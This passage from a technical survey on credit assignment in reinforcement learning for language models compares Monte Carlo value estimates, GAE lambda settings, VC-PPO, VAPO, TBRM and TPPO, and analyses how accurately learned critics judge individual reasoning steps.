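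When used in training, the better of the method's two versions reached an average accuracy of 23.3% on three maths benchmarks for OLMo-3-7B, compared with 20.7% for the best simpler rule. For Nemotron-9B, it reached 45.1%, compared with 40.9%. The gain for Qwen3-4B was only 0.9 points. After training, Qwen's continuations from the same branching point gave the same final answer 63% of the time, up from about 5% for the base model. When the outcomes agree, the advantages are zero wherever the branch is, which may explain the small gain. On programming problems with Nemotron-9B, branching at the midpoint did slightly better than the method.

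### Sampled values as step labels

Monte Carlo estimates can also replace the human labels used to train a process reward model. According to *CATPO* (2026), Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM automated this labelling in 2024 by sampling continuations from intermediate steps. A step's label can be the share of its continuations that succeed, or simply whether any of them do. The idea has since spread beyond maths, and Pan and colleagues mention a related method for systems that look up documents.

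Such labels measure a step's value rather than its correctness, as the Qwen team's results suggested. Yes-or-no labels, which mark a step correct if any continuation succeeds, add further errors. If the policy recovers from a wrong step 10% of the time, the chance that the step is labelled correct is 1 − 0.9⁸ = 57% with eight continuations and 97% with 32. Sampling fewer continuations makes the opposite error more likely. If every step of a ten-step correct solution has a value of 0.3, each has a 6% chance that all eight continuations fail, so the chance that at least one step is wrongly marked as an error is about 45%.

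The share of successful continuations converges on the true value as the number of samples grows, so it is the right kind of target for a critic. If the true success probability is p and K continuations are sampled, the only error is sampling noise with variance p(1 − p)/K, until the policy changes and the stored labels go out of date.

### Environments that cannot be reset

Sampling a fresh continuation from partway through an attempt requires restoring the state at that point. For a maths problem, that state is just the text so far. An agent that has edited files or put items in a shopping basket has also changed its environment, and feeding the conversation back to the model does not undo those changes.

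A sandbox, which is an isolated software environment, can solve this by saving and restoring its state. *Branching Policy Optimization* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saved snapshots at points where the policy was uncertain about its next action, and let it try several alternatives from each. A snapshot took 0.04 seconds in a simulated web shop and 1.9 seconds for software repairs, where a full attempt took about three minutes. The baseline for each attempt was the average return of the other attempts from the same snapshot. The paper proves that this baseline removes the part of the variance that the earlier actions explain. After the first step of the running example, that part is the drop from 0.25 to 0.16.

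| Method | Web shop | Household tasks | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 58.2% | 54.7% | 19.4% |
| GRPO | 62.1% | 60.5% | 24.0% |
| VinePPO, reimplemented | 63.5% | 61.2% | 25.1% |
| Branching from snapshots | 67.8% | 66.4% | 29.8% |

The version of VinePPO in this comparison sampled only eight extra continuations per task, from randomly chosen states, so its sampling was much sparser than the original's. The gain over unbranched sampling seems better supported. With about 13 attempts per task each in the web shop, branching reached 67.8% and independent attempts reached 62.4%. Branching at the most uncertain actions also beat branching at random by 3.3 points. Uncertainty may be a better guide to where to branch here than in written reasoning, because the branches separate whole actions rather than individual words.

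The theory is weaker for the actions before a branch. Advantages computed among attempts from one snapshot average to zero whether the earlier actions were good or bad, so they do not measure whether those actions helped. The algorithm still passes them back to the earlier actions. Turning this off lowered success by 1.8 to 2.4 points, and the proof does not explain why.

Live websites, other people and sent emails cannot be returned to a saved state. Zhang shows that logged text alone may then not show even whether an action's credit is positive or negative. Suppose a hidden condition determines which of two commands an agent tries, and every recorded attempt succeeds. The log does not show whether the other command would have failed, so either one could be better. Trying both commands from the same fully restored state removes the ambiguity. Of the 42 papers Zhang examined in detail, 19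 propose a mechanism to address limited replay.

### Does re-feeding text restore the original computation?

Matteson (2026) argues in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* that feeding the text back to a model does not exactly reproduce the original computation, even when the text is the whole state. While a model writes, the software caches intermediate results for every token. Recomputing them from the text changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, so the sums round differently. This slightly changes the next-token probabilities, which can occasionally change which token the software samples.

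Matteson measured the effect on GSM8K problems with three models. At tokens where the top two candidates had similar probabilities, he compared continuations from the chosen token with those from the runner-up. He ran each comparison twice from the original cache and once from re-fed text, using the same random seeds. In the main test, with K = 4, the sign of the estimated credit (positive, negative or zero) differed between the two cached runs in 15.1% of cases, and between the first cached run and the re-fed run in 33.8%. Across six set-ups, re-feeding added 14 to 28 percentage points of disagreement. Software that always adds numbers in the same order removed all of it, which is strong evidence that the order of addition was the cause.

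This matters much less for value estimation than it might seem. Most of the changes were to or from zero, and the sign reversed in 3.9% of cases, compared with 1.1% between the cached runs. The average shift was −0.011, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The shared seeds also make the cached runs far more alike than independent samples. With K = 4 and a success rate of 0.5 after either token, two independent estimates would disagree about two thirds of the time. Once rounding changes a token, the rest of the continuation is effectively a new random draw, which the variance p(1 − p)/K already accounts for.

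Replay noise matters when the estimates are used to pick out individual tokens. When Matteson selected the tokens with an estimated effect of at least 0.5, the cached and re-fed runs shared 68% of their combined selections, while the two cached runs shared 84%. He recommends using the order-preserving software or, failing that, resuming from the cache, and in either case repeating the measurement to see how much it varies. He develops a tool for saving such caches, but he ran these experiments on standard software, and the fix he prefers does not need his tool.

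## Bias and variance when the critic predicts its own targets

Sampling fresh continuations requires generating a lot of extra text, whereas a trained critic already predicts a value at every token. An algorithm can therefore bootstrap, which means crediting an early token using the critic's prediction from slightly later in the same completion instead of the final outcome. This prediction is less noisy than the final outcome but, unlike the outcome, may be wrong on average.

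### One-step errors, the lambda-return and GAE

The basic quantity is the one-step error, also known as the temporal-difference error. Without discounting it is

δ_t = r_t + V_φ(s_{t+1}) − V_φ(s_t)

The one-step error is the change in the critic's prediction when one more token arrives, plus any reward for that token. No token follows the last one, so its error is R − V_φ(s_t). For earlier tokens, the one-step error equals the token's advantage if the critic is exact.

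Generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2015, adds up the one-step errors from a token onward and shrinks each by a further factor of lambda:

Â_t = δ_t + λδ_{t+1} + λ²δ_{t+2} + …

The matching value target is the lambda-return, G_t^λ = V_φ(s_t) + Â_t. With lambda at 0 only the first error survives, so the target is simply the critic's prediction one token later. With lambda at 1, every intermediate prediction appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

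Â_t = [V_φ(s_{t+1}) − V_φ(s_t)] + [V_φ(s_{t+2}) − V_φ(s_{t+1})] + … + [R − V_φ(s_{t+N})] = R − V_φ(s_t)

Here N is the number of tokens that follow token t. The lambda-return is then R, the observed return. For settings in between, collecting the terms gives

G_t^λ = (1 − λ)[V_φ(s_{t+1}) + λV_φ(s_{t+2}) + … + λ^(N−1)V_φ(s_{t+N})] + λ^N R

The weights add up to 1, so the lambda-return is an average of N predictions and one real outcome.

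The running example shows how using the critic's predictions in its targets reduces their variance. At the prompt, the observed return is 0 or 1, with a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25. An exact critic's prediction after the first step is 0.8 or 0.2, which has the same mean but a variance of only 0.09. Bootstrapping removes the other 0.16, which comes from chance after the first step.

### Bias in the value and bias in the update

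A critic's prediction is biased when it differs from the true value of the prefix. A biased prediction does not always make the policy update biased, because the update's bias is the difference between its average over many completions and the true gradient.

Suppose that the critic is right about the prompt (0.5) and about step B (0.2) but puts the value after step A at 0.4, when it is really 0.8. For a completion that chooses A, the one-step errors are 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 and then R − 0.4, so the estimated advantage of A is −0.1 + λ(R − 0.4). Since R averages 0.8 after A, the results are:

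| Lambda | Average advantage of A | Variance of that advantage | Average gradient for the first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10 | 0 | 0.050 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | +0.10 | 0.040 | 0.100 |
| 0.95 | +0.28 | 0.144 | 0.145 |
| 1 | +0.30 | 0.160 | 0.150 |

At lambda = 1, the advantage estimates average to the true +0.3, however wrong the critic is about step A. Setting lambda to 0 removes the noise but gives a good step a negative advantage every time.

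In the last column, the average gradient still favours A even at lambda = 0, because B's advantage is lower, at −0.3. The bias shrinks the update to a third of its correct size but doesn't change its direction. The update would reverse only if the critic put the value after A below 0.2. The bias comes from the difference between the critic's errors after A and after B. If both predictions were 0.3 too high, the average gradient would be exactly right at any lambda.

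An error in the critic's value for the prompt also leaves the average gradient unchanged, because V_φ(x) is a baseline for the first step. If the critic put this value at 0.9, the average gradient would stay at 0.15, but at lambda = 1 the variance of the gradient estimate would double from 0.04 to 0.08. At lambda = 1, a wrong critic therefore adds noise but no bias, provided it made its predictions before training on the same completions. With lambda below 1, the gradient is guaranteed to be unbiased only if the critic is accurate.

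Bootstrapping can also affect what the critic learns. With a one-step target and the same mistake about A, the targets at the prompt are 0.4 and 0.2, so the critic would learn a value of 0.3 instead of 0.5. The error spreads backwards until later training corrects its source.

A critic that predicts its own targets can be slow to correct its errors. If it overestimates the value of every prefix by c, the average lambda-return N tokens before the end is too high by c(1 − λ^N). With lambda at 0.95 and 100 tokens to go, the target contains 99.4% of the old error, so fitting it perfectly would remove just 0.6%. Errors disappear first near the end of the answer and only later at earlier prefixes, whereas training on observed returns corrects every prefix at once.

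### How length changes the meaning of lambda

The default of 0.95 in most PPO software comes from simulated robots and Atari games. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, point out that rewards in those tasks accumulate along the way, which makes returns very noisy. A language model usually gets one bounded reward at the end, and the weight of that reward at a token N steps earlier is λ^N:

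| Lambda | 100 tokens earlier | 1,000 tokens earlier | 8,192 tokens earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.006 | about 10^(−22) | practically 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.00004 | practically 0 |
| 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.0003 |
| 0.999888 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On a long answer, lambda = 0.95 therefore behaves much more like lambda = 0 than lambda = 1. In the example, if the critic keeps underestimating the value by 0.4 for 100 tokens after step A, the average advantage of A at lambda = 0.95 is −0.098, almost the same as at lambda = 0. If the underestimate ends after 20 tokens, the average is +0.04.

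When λ^N is small, the targets for early tokens depend little on the reward and mostly on the critic's predictions. Papers often describe this as the reward signal fading away, which is slightly misleading because an accurate critic would carry the same information back with less noise. A small λ^N causes trouble only if the critic is poor.

Relying on a poor critic can change the length of answers even when the checker ignores length. A token that ends the answer is credited with the real reward, while a token that continues it is credited mostly with the critic's later predictions. Training therefore favors stopping if those predictions are uniformly too low, and continuing if they are uniformly too high. The bias is again c(1 − λ^N), which is zero at λ = 1.

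### VC-PPO: pretrained critics and separate lambdas

Yuan and colleagues at ByteDance found that PPO failed badly on long reasoning. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on past AIME problems and similarly hard ones, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. When they set lambda to 0.95 and, as is common, started the critic from a reward model, answers quickly became much shorter and accuracy on recent AIME problems ended at 5.6%.

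Yuan and colleagues traced part of the problem to starting the critic from a reward model. A reward model learns to score only finished answers, and it tended to give unfinished ones lower scores the less complete they were. The critic's predictions therefore rose as each answer went on, which gave early tokens positive advantages whether or not they helped. Yuan and colleagues say that this made the policy favour early tokens and hence short answers. This explanation seems incomplete, because a bonus that is the same for every possible next token cancels out of the average update. The bias towards stopping described above may fill the gap, since a critic that underrates unfinished answers makes it look better to finish now.

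Their method, Value-Calibrated PPO (VC-PPO), makes two changes:

1. Before training the policy, hold it fixed, sample answers from it and train the critic on their observed returns.
2. During training, use separate lambdas. The critic learns from observed returns (lambda = 1), while the policy's advantages use a lower setting, 0.95 by default.

The reasoning behind the second change is that the critic and the policy cope differently with noise. A critic trained on noisy but unbiased targets learns their average, whereas noise in the advantages directly disturbs the policy. The ablations limited the context to 8,000 tokens:

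| Method | Lambda for the critic | Lambda for the policy | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.95 | 0.95 | 5.6% |
| GRPO | no critic | no critic | 35.8% |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 0.9 | 34.3% |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 0.95 | 41.3% |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 0.99 | 41.9% |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 1 | 29.4% |

With a 16,000-token context, VC-PPO reached 48.8% and GRPO 38.9%. On programming problems from Codeforces, the two were practically level (12.8% and 12.6%).

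The 12.5-point gap between policy lambdas of 0.99 and 1 is the most informative result here. At 0.99, the early tokens of a long answer get almost all their credit from the critic, so the pretrained critic must have been accurate enough for the reduction in noise to outweigh its bias. Accuracy after 100 steps of policy training also seemed to depend on how long the critic was pretrained. It was 20.6% with 50 steps of pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the longest pretraining overfitted, though with so few test problems the drop could be due to chance.

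The paper's run "without" separate lambdas has exactly the same AIME scores as its run with both lambdas at 1. They are probably the same run, in which case the paper never tests a pretrained critic that learns from its own predictions. Errors in the critic's predictions also bias the policy gradient whenever the policy's lambda is below 1, although the paper offers a proof that using a critic trained with a different lambda adds no bias. The proof correctly removes V_φ(s_t), which is a baseline, but the critic's later predictions remain inside the return.

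### VAPO: adapting lambda to the answer

The same group extended this work a month later. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, kept critic pretraining and separate lambdas, and set the policy's lambda according to the length l of each answer:

λ = 1 − 1/(αl), with α = 0.05

The weights on successive one-step errors then add up to about l/20, so the estimate looks ahead by roughly 5% of the answer, however long it is. The rule gives 0.8 for an answer of 100 tokens, 0.95 for 400 and 0.9975 for 8,000. (Below 20 tokens the formula turns negative, so it needs a floor.)

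The rule changes the distance over which the estimate averages the critic's predictions. At 0.95, the estimate depends mainly on the next 20 tokens, over which the value of a long answer may hardly change. At 0.9975, it covers about 400 tokens, enough for a whole passage of reasoning to succeed or fail. Under the rule, the final reward's weight in the first token's estimate is still close to e^(−20), or about two billionths, for any long answer.

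*VAPO* trained Qwen2.5-32B and measured average accuracy over 32 attempts at each problem of the 2024 AIME:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full VAPO | 60% |
| Without critic pretraining | 11% |
| Without separate lambdas | 33% |
| Without length-adaptive lambda | 45% |
| Without the looser upper limit on probability increases | 46% |
| Without equal weights for all tokens in the policy loss | 53% |
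| Without extra imitation of correct answers | 54% |
| Without repeated sampling of each prompt | 55% |
| Ordinary PPO | 5% |

For comparison, *VAPO* reports 47% for a model that DeepSeek trained with GRPO from the same base, and 50% for DAPO, an improved version of GRPO. Three runs of the full method all peaked between 60% and 61%.

The three changes that concern the critic and lambda have three of the four largest effects, and removing pretraining brought back the collapse in length. The drops from removing each change add up to far more than the total gain over PPO, so the changes depend on each other, and the table doesn't show how much any one of them would help alone. VAPO's ten-point lead over DAPO comes partly from imitating its own correct answers, not just from the critic. Without that imitation, the lead would be four points.

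There is also no theory behind α = 0.05. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO* (2025) leaves deriving optimal adaptive rules for credit assignment to future work.

### Evidence for lambda = 1

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, took the opposite approach, using plain PPO with lambda set to 1. They started from Qwen2.5 base models, gave the critic a randomly initialised output layer, rewarded only correct final answers and dropped the usual penalty for drifting from the original policy. In each round, they sampled 64 answers to each of 128 problems and updated the policy with one gradient step and the critic with twelve.

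Open-Reasoner-Zero's 32-billion-parameter model scored 48.1% on the 2024 AIME and 92.2% on MATH-500. DeepSeek's GRPO-trained model from the same base had scored 47.0% and 91.6%, with about ten times as many training steps. Because the training data also differed, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using a critic instead of a group baseline. It does show that training with a critic used purely as a baseline can produce good results at this scale.

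They also compared lambda at 1 and at 0.95. The training reward rose quickly and settled at about 0.8 with lambda at 1, but with lambda at 0.95 it rose slowly and fluctuated, and answer lengths became unstable. This agrees with the comparison in *DeepSeek-R1* described earlier, which used a 16-billion-parameter model with 2.4 billion parameters active per token. According to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek-R1, the Logic-RL project found PPO with lambda at 1 significantly better than GRPO in accuracy and reward.

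These results seem to contradict VC-PPO, where a policy lambda of 0.95 beat 1 by twelve points. The most likely explanation is that the critics differed in quality. VC-PPO pretrained its critic on observed returns before the policy depended on it, whereas Open-Reasoner-Zero started with a critic that had not been trained on the task. Open-Reasoner-Zero also averaged each policy update over 8,192 answers, which reduces the effect of the extra noise at lambda = 1. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so the explanation is still a guess, but it fits the theory well.

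### Just below 1

Venkatraman and colleagues criticize several earlier studies, including *DeepSeek-R1* and Open-Reasoner-Zero, for comparing λ = 0.95 with λ = 1, which skips nearly the whole useful range for long answers. In August 2026 they tested 0.999888 against 1 with Qwen3-4B on Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles. They chose 0.999888 so that the first token of an 8,192-token answer would keep 40% of its weight on the real reward. Answers in this test were limited to 6,144 tokens, so the weight never fell below 50%.

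The slightly lower setting earned clearly more reward, both with an ordinary critic and with one that saw the reference answer. A difference of about one part in 9,000 sounds too small to matter, but its effect on noise can be large. If the critic is accurate, the one-step errors are uncorrelated and the variance of the advantage is

Var(Â_t) = Var(δ_t) + λ²Var(δ_{t+1}) + λ⁴Var(δ_{t+2}) + …

If the critic is accurate and uncertainty about the outcome resolves evenly over 6,144 tokens, lambda = 0.999888 cuts the variance of the first token's advantage by about 46%. An inaccurate critic would reduce the variance less and add some bias, but at least half the weight stays on the real outcome.

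The evidence is limited to one model, one set of tasks and two runs per setting. Venkatraman and colleagues kept lambda at 1 in their main experiments to keep the updates unbiased. For an 8,192-token answer, VAPO's rule would set lambda to 0.9976, which would make the updates depend far more on the critic. Nobody has compared the two settings directly. How low lambda can go depends on the critic, and an in-context critic described later works even with lambda at 0.

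### Does lambda = 1 magnify the critic's errors?

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, argue against λ = 1 because it makes PPO highly sensitive to critic errors, especially on long answers. They assume that each one-step error before the last token is at most ε in size. The total error in the average loss is then at most about ε/(1 − λ) when λ is below 1, but it can grow to about εT/2 at λ = 1, where T is the length of the answer.

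The bound is correct but very loose. It allows all the one-step errors to have the same sign, but at lambda = 1 they cancel, leaving R − V_φ(s_t). With ε = 0.01 and T = 2,000, the bound is 10, yet if rewards and predictions both lie between 0 and 1, the actual advantage cannot exceed 1 in absolute value. The same cancellation makes the critic's target at lambda = 1 exactly the observed return, so it cannot overshoot as they worry it could. The real drawback of lambda = 1 is the randomness of the outcome, which is bounded at any length.

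They also argue that PPO with lambda below 1 encourages long answers when the model fails and short ones when it succeeds. They show that, for a fixed negative reward, the average loss per token shrinks as the answer gets longer. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so every answer earned −0.5, and its answers got longer as the loss fell.

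The correlation is weak evidence for the mechanism, since dividing a fixed penalty by a greater length always gives a smaller average. The loss value in a policy gradient method is also not what training ultimately improves. But the bias in favour of continuing would produce the same behaviour. A critic that has not yet learned that these problems are hopeless predicts too high a value, so the token that ends the answer receives the real penalty while tokens that continue it receive the critic's overestimate. The effect should fade once the critic correctly predicts −0.5 everywhere.

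### Reading values from the policy's own logits

Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization (TBRM) avoids these choices by training no critic at all. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, obtain values from the policy's logits, the raw scores that a language model gives to possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities. Write z(s, a) for the logit of token a at prefix s. Then

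π(a | s) = exp(z(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(z(s, b))

Adding the same constant to all the logits at a prefix leaves the probabilities unchanged. The logits therefore contain one spare number per prefix, and TBRM uses it to store a value:

V(s) = log Σ_b exp(z(s, b))

Each logit is then V(s) + log π(a | s), which TBRM treats as the action value.

The goal is to maximise the reward minus a penalty, with strength β, for drifting away from a reference policy π_ref, usually the model before training. For the best policy under this goal, the values at neighbouring prefixes satisfy

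V(s_t) + log π(a_t | s_t) − log π_ref(a_t | s_t) = r_t/β + V(s_{t+1})

This is a Bellman equation, the general name for a rule linking the value of one state to that of the next. The older method of Bellman residual minimisation squares the difference between the two sides at each token. TBRM first adds the differences over the whole completion y and squares only the total. The intermediate values cancel, as they do in GAE at lambda = 1, which leaves

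( V(x) + log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) − R/β )²

One completion and its final reward are enough to compute this loss. In the running example, with β = 1 and the starting policy as reference, the loss is zero when V(x) = log(0.5e + 0.5) = 0.62. Correct completions are then e^(0.38) = 1.46 times as likely as under the starting policy, wrong ones are e^(−0.62) = 0.54 times as likely, and the probability of step A rises from 0.5 to 0.64.

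These values describe the best policy that the penalty allows, whereas a critic's predictions describe the current policy. The experiments used β = 0.002, which makes the penalty tiny. When multiplied by β to put them on the scale of the reward, the ideal values would be 0.9996 after step A and 0.9968 after step B, although the starting policy succeeds 80% of the time after A and 20% after B. The best policy would choose A with probability 0.8, but it is hard to tell from these values how a half-written answer is likely to turn out.

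TBRM also gives no separate credit to individual tokens within a completion, so differences between tokens emerge only over many completions. In the gradient of the loss, every token's log-probability has the same multiplier, which depends on the final reward, V(x) and how far the completion's probability has drifted. In this respect, TBRM resembles a group method with a learned baseline for each prompt.

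*Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026), which applies the method to arithmetic, gives a different reason for using whole completions. When the next state is random, squaring a single sampled residual also penalises the randomness, so an unbiased gradient requires two independent samples of the next state. The paper credits TBRM with avoiding this double-sampling problem. Ordinary text does not have the problem, because the chosen token fixes the next prefix, whose value can be computed exactly from the logits. The practical advantage of whole completions is that the final reward reaches every token directly.

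Yuan, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 problems and tested it on six mathematics benchmarks. With one completion per prompt, TBRM averaged 42.9% and PPO 41.9%, although PPO scored higher on the 2024 AIME (25.4% against 24.1%). TBRM also used a third less memory and 22.5% less time than PPO in this setting. With four completions per prompt, TBRM averaged 45.4% and GRPO 44.1%. In the first version of the paper, they wrote that TBRM "consistently outperforms" PPO and GRPO. In the later conference version they wrote "matches or surpasses", which fits the results better. They limited answers to 2,048 tokens during training, so the results do not show how TBRM would compare on the much longer answers where the choice of lambda matters most.

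## How well learned critics judge individual steps

How far an algorithm can rely on a critic depends on how accurately the critic estimates the value of partial answers. Researchers test this by sampling many continuations from the same prefix and treating their average return as the true value. These tests suggest that ordinary critics learn to estimate how hard a problem is but learn very little about which steps help solve it.

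### Four measures that can disagree

Explained variance compares the critic's squared errors with the spread of the true values:

EV = 1 − Σ(v − v̂)² / Σ(v − v̄)²

Here v is the true value of a prefix, v̂ is the critic's prediction and v̄ is the average true value. A perfect critic scores 1, a critic that always predicts v̄ scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. Mean absolute error is the average distance between v̂ and v.

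Two other measures assess individual steps directly. A ranking test checks whether the critic, given several possible next steps from the same prefix, predicts the highest value for the best one. Sign accuracy is how often the prediction moves in the same direction as the true value between two points in an answer, so guessing scores 50%.

Here are three possible critics for the running example, with explained variance and error calculated over the two prefixes after the first step:

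| Predictions at x, x · A, x · B | Explained variance | Mean absolute error | Ranks A above B? | Sign accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.8, 0.2 (exact) | 1 | 0 | Yes | 100% |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.30 | No | 0% (no change predicted) |
| 0.07, 0.10, 0.05 | −1.85 | 0.43 | Yes | 100% |

The last critic scores very poorly on the first two measures, but it is the only one of the two flawed critics that ranks A as the better step.

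Across many prompts, a critic can also get a high explained variance with predictions that ignore the steps. Suppose the policy solves half of the prompts 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time, so the returns have a variance of 0.25. A critic that predicts the prompt's success rate, 0.95 or 0.05, at every token accounts for 0.45² = 0.2025 of that 0.25, or 81%. Its explained variance is at least as high when measured against true values instead of returns, because the variance of the true values grows from 0.2025 at the prompt to at most 0.25 at the end.

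During training, this calculation can use only observed returns, so chance limits the score. After the first step of the running example, even an exact critic explains only 0.09/0.25 = 36% of the variance in returns. An exact critic can therefore score lower on one set of prompts (36%) than a critic with no information about individual steps scores on another (81%).

### What PPO's critic gets right and wrong

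Kazemnejad and colleagues examined PPO's critic to find out why VinePPO trained better policies. They estimated the reference value of each prefix from 256 sampled continuations, which keeps its standard error below about 0.03. The critic's explained variance was between 0.7 and 0.9 across their tasks, which they took as a sign that it was well trained. But when they used it to rank five possible next steps, it identified the best one at close to the chance rate of 20% for most of training. VinePPO's averages of nine continuations did much better on the same test, so the steps did differ in value. The critic learned from observed returns, so bootstrapping cannot have caused its failure.

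Another measure of accuracy is the share of estimates that fall within 0.05 of the reference value. For DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH, the critic improved to 65%, while VinePPO's averages scored between 70% and 90%. This measure mostly reflects accuracy at easy prefixes, where the outcome is nearly settled. VinePPO averages nine outcomes of 0 or 1, so each estimate is a multiple of 1/9. The multiples closest to 0.5 are 0.056 away, so VinePPO never counts as correct at a prefix with a value of 0.5, and its high scores must come largely from the easy prefixes.

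The critic's error grew as the answer went on. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that it memorised early steps, which resemble its training data, and failed to generalise to the more varied later ones. But the error would also grow, without any memorisation, if the critic's predictions depended only on the prompt's difficulty. In the running example, a constant prediction of 0.5 is correct at the prompt, off by 0.3 after the first step and off by 0.5 once the outcome is certain.

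Wang and colleagues, who developed TPPO, compared a critic's predictions with measured changes in value within an answer. At each of five points during the training of Qwen3-8B-Base, they took 64 prompts with eight answers each and marked nine positions in each answer, from 10% to 90% of the way through. They sampled 128 continuations from each position to measure its value. In one answer, a correct step was followed by the false claim that x = 0 was the only solution. The measured value fell by 0.992, but the critic's prediction rose by 0.036. Overall, the critic's sign accuracy fell from 50.3% at the first checkpoint to 45.9% at the last.

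Even a perfect critic would score below 100% on this measure, because the test counts every nonzero change in the measured value, including changes caused only by sampling noise. But noise pulls the score towards 50%, so it doesn't explain a score below that. One possible cause is a steady drift in the critic's predictions. For example, if they tend to fall as an answer gets longer while most true values rise, the critic will be wrong more than half the time.

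### Critics that predict the group average

In *Hista and Numca*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) built the State Value Estimation Benchmark (SVEB) to compare critics with estimates that need less compute. In the first test, they used about 1,000 maths problems and 5,000 partial solutions, and estimated the true value of each partial solution from 20 continuations. They kept the policy fixed and trained a critic of the same size (1.5 billion parameters) on 40 completions per problem.

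Predicting the group average of those 40 completions for every prefix gave a mean absolute error of 0.164. A critic tested on unseen problems had an error of 0.161 with lambda at 1 and 0.169 with lambda at 0.95. When Chen and colleagues tested critics on their training completions, the errors were 0.152 and 0.158, respectively. The critic's predictions also stayed very close to the group average at individual prefixes, and the researchers conclude that the critic collapses to this baseline.

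Values changed within answers, and the critic missed most of the change. If partial solutions contained no useful information, the value would stay at its starting point and predicting the group average would be correct. Sampling noise in the group average and the reference would then produce an average difference of at most about 0.11, but the observed difference was 0.164.

The differences between individual tokens seem to be much smaller. In *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) selected prefixes from 500 maths problems where Qwen3-1.7B was especially uncertain about the next token. Each prefix had about five plausible candidates, and they sampled 128 continuations from each candidate. The gap in estimated value between the best and worst candidates averaged 7.3 percentage points. Sampling noise could account for most of this, because five candidates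 that all had a true value of 0.8 would show an average gap of about 8 points.

There was still some signal. A simple linear predictor that read four numbers from one of the model's internal layers correctly ordered 58.7% of candidate pairs at least 8 points apart, compared with 50.9% for the model's own next-token probabilities. The 58.7% is slightly inflated because it was the best result from many layers and settings. More convincingly, using a similar predictor to choose tokens on 100 new problems raised the success rate from 50.2% to 54.5%, a gain of 4.3 points (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 8.3). A critic that ranks single tokens barely above chance may therefore be missing less than it seems, but this doesn't explain poor rankings of whole steps, where VinePPO's averages found clear differences.

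### TPPO: adding up changes in log-odds

Tracking-Value PPO (TPPO) changes the form of the critic's output so that it describes how the value changes along an answer. It starts from Bayes' rule. When the reward is 0 or 1, the value is a probability of success, and each new token is evidence about whether the answer will succeed:

V(s · a) = V(s) P(a | s, success) / π(a | s)

1 − V(s · a) = (1 − V(s)) P(a | s, failure) / π(a | s)

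Dividing the first line by the second removes π(a | s). Taking logarithms then gives

logit V(s · a) = logit V(s) + log [ P(a | s, success) / P(a | s, failure) ]

where logit V means log(V/(1 − V)), the log-odds of success. Each token adds the logarithm of a ratio that compares how common it is among successful continuations with how common it is among failures.

In the running example, the log-odds at the prompt are ln(0.5/0.5) = 0. Step A appears in 80% of successful completions and 20% of failures, so it adds ln 4 = 1.39. The value after A is 4/(1 + 4) = 0.8, which is correct. Step B subtracts ln 4, which gives a value of 0.2.

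TPPO's critic outputs one number f(s_i) at each position and adds them up:

V_φ(s_t) = σ( f(s_1) + f(s_2) + … + f(s_t) )

The sigmoid function σ converts log-odds back into a probability. The training target at every token is still the final outcome, and the loss is cross-entropy.

Any sequence of predictions strictly between 0 and 1 can take this form, so the sum gives the critic no new knowledge. What changes is how it learns. An ordinary critic's output at one token affects one prediction, but each of TPPO's outputs affects every later prediction in the answer. For an answer of T tokens, the derivative of the loss with respect to output i is

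(1/T) Σ_{t≥i} ( V_φ(s_t) − R )

and so each output learns from the errors at its own position and all later ones. Wang and colleagues note that nothing guarantees that the outputs will match the true log-ratios.

Output statistics suggest that learned critics don't closely track the value of individual steps. The first output averaged −0.027 with a standard deviation of 0.005, so the critic starts at about 0.49 for nearly every prompt, easy or hard. Later outputs averaged −0.00054. At that rate, 1,000 tokens would lower the prediction from 0.49 to 0.36, so the critic may partly have learned that long answers tend to fail.

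### Why benchmark scores rose more than sign accuracy

TPPO's sign accuracy was about 53% at the end of training, similar to its accuracy in the earlier test with a fixed policy. Even when that test counted only changes larger than one standard error, accuracy was 53.9%. Yet with eight answers per prompt, TPPO raised the average score on seven maths benchmarks from PPO's 34.6% to 41.6% for Qwen3-4B-Base, and from 37.5% to 45.9% for Qwen3-8B-Base. These gains of 7.0 and 8.4 points seem far too large for a critic that gets the direction of change wrong almost half the time.

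Sign accuracy may understate how good the critic is, because it counts small and large changes equally. If 5% of the intervals contain a decisive step, a critic that gets all of those right and guesses on the rest scores only 52.5%. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps have an advantage close to zero, so this is plausible, but the TPPO paper doesn't break down its results by size of change.

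In these experiments, how close the critic's predictions are to the true value also matters more than whether they move in the right direction at each step, because with lambda = 1 the critic serves only as a baseline. A more accurate baseline reduces noise even if the critic can't tell which step caused a change. On AIME answers, TPPO's predictions had a lower absolute error than PPO's at every position tested.

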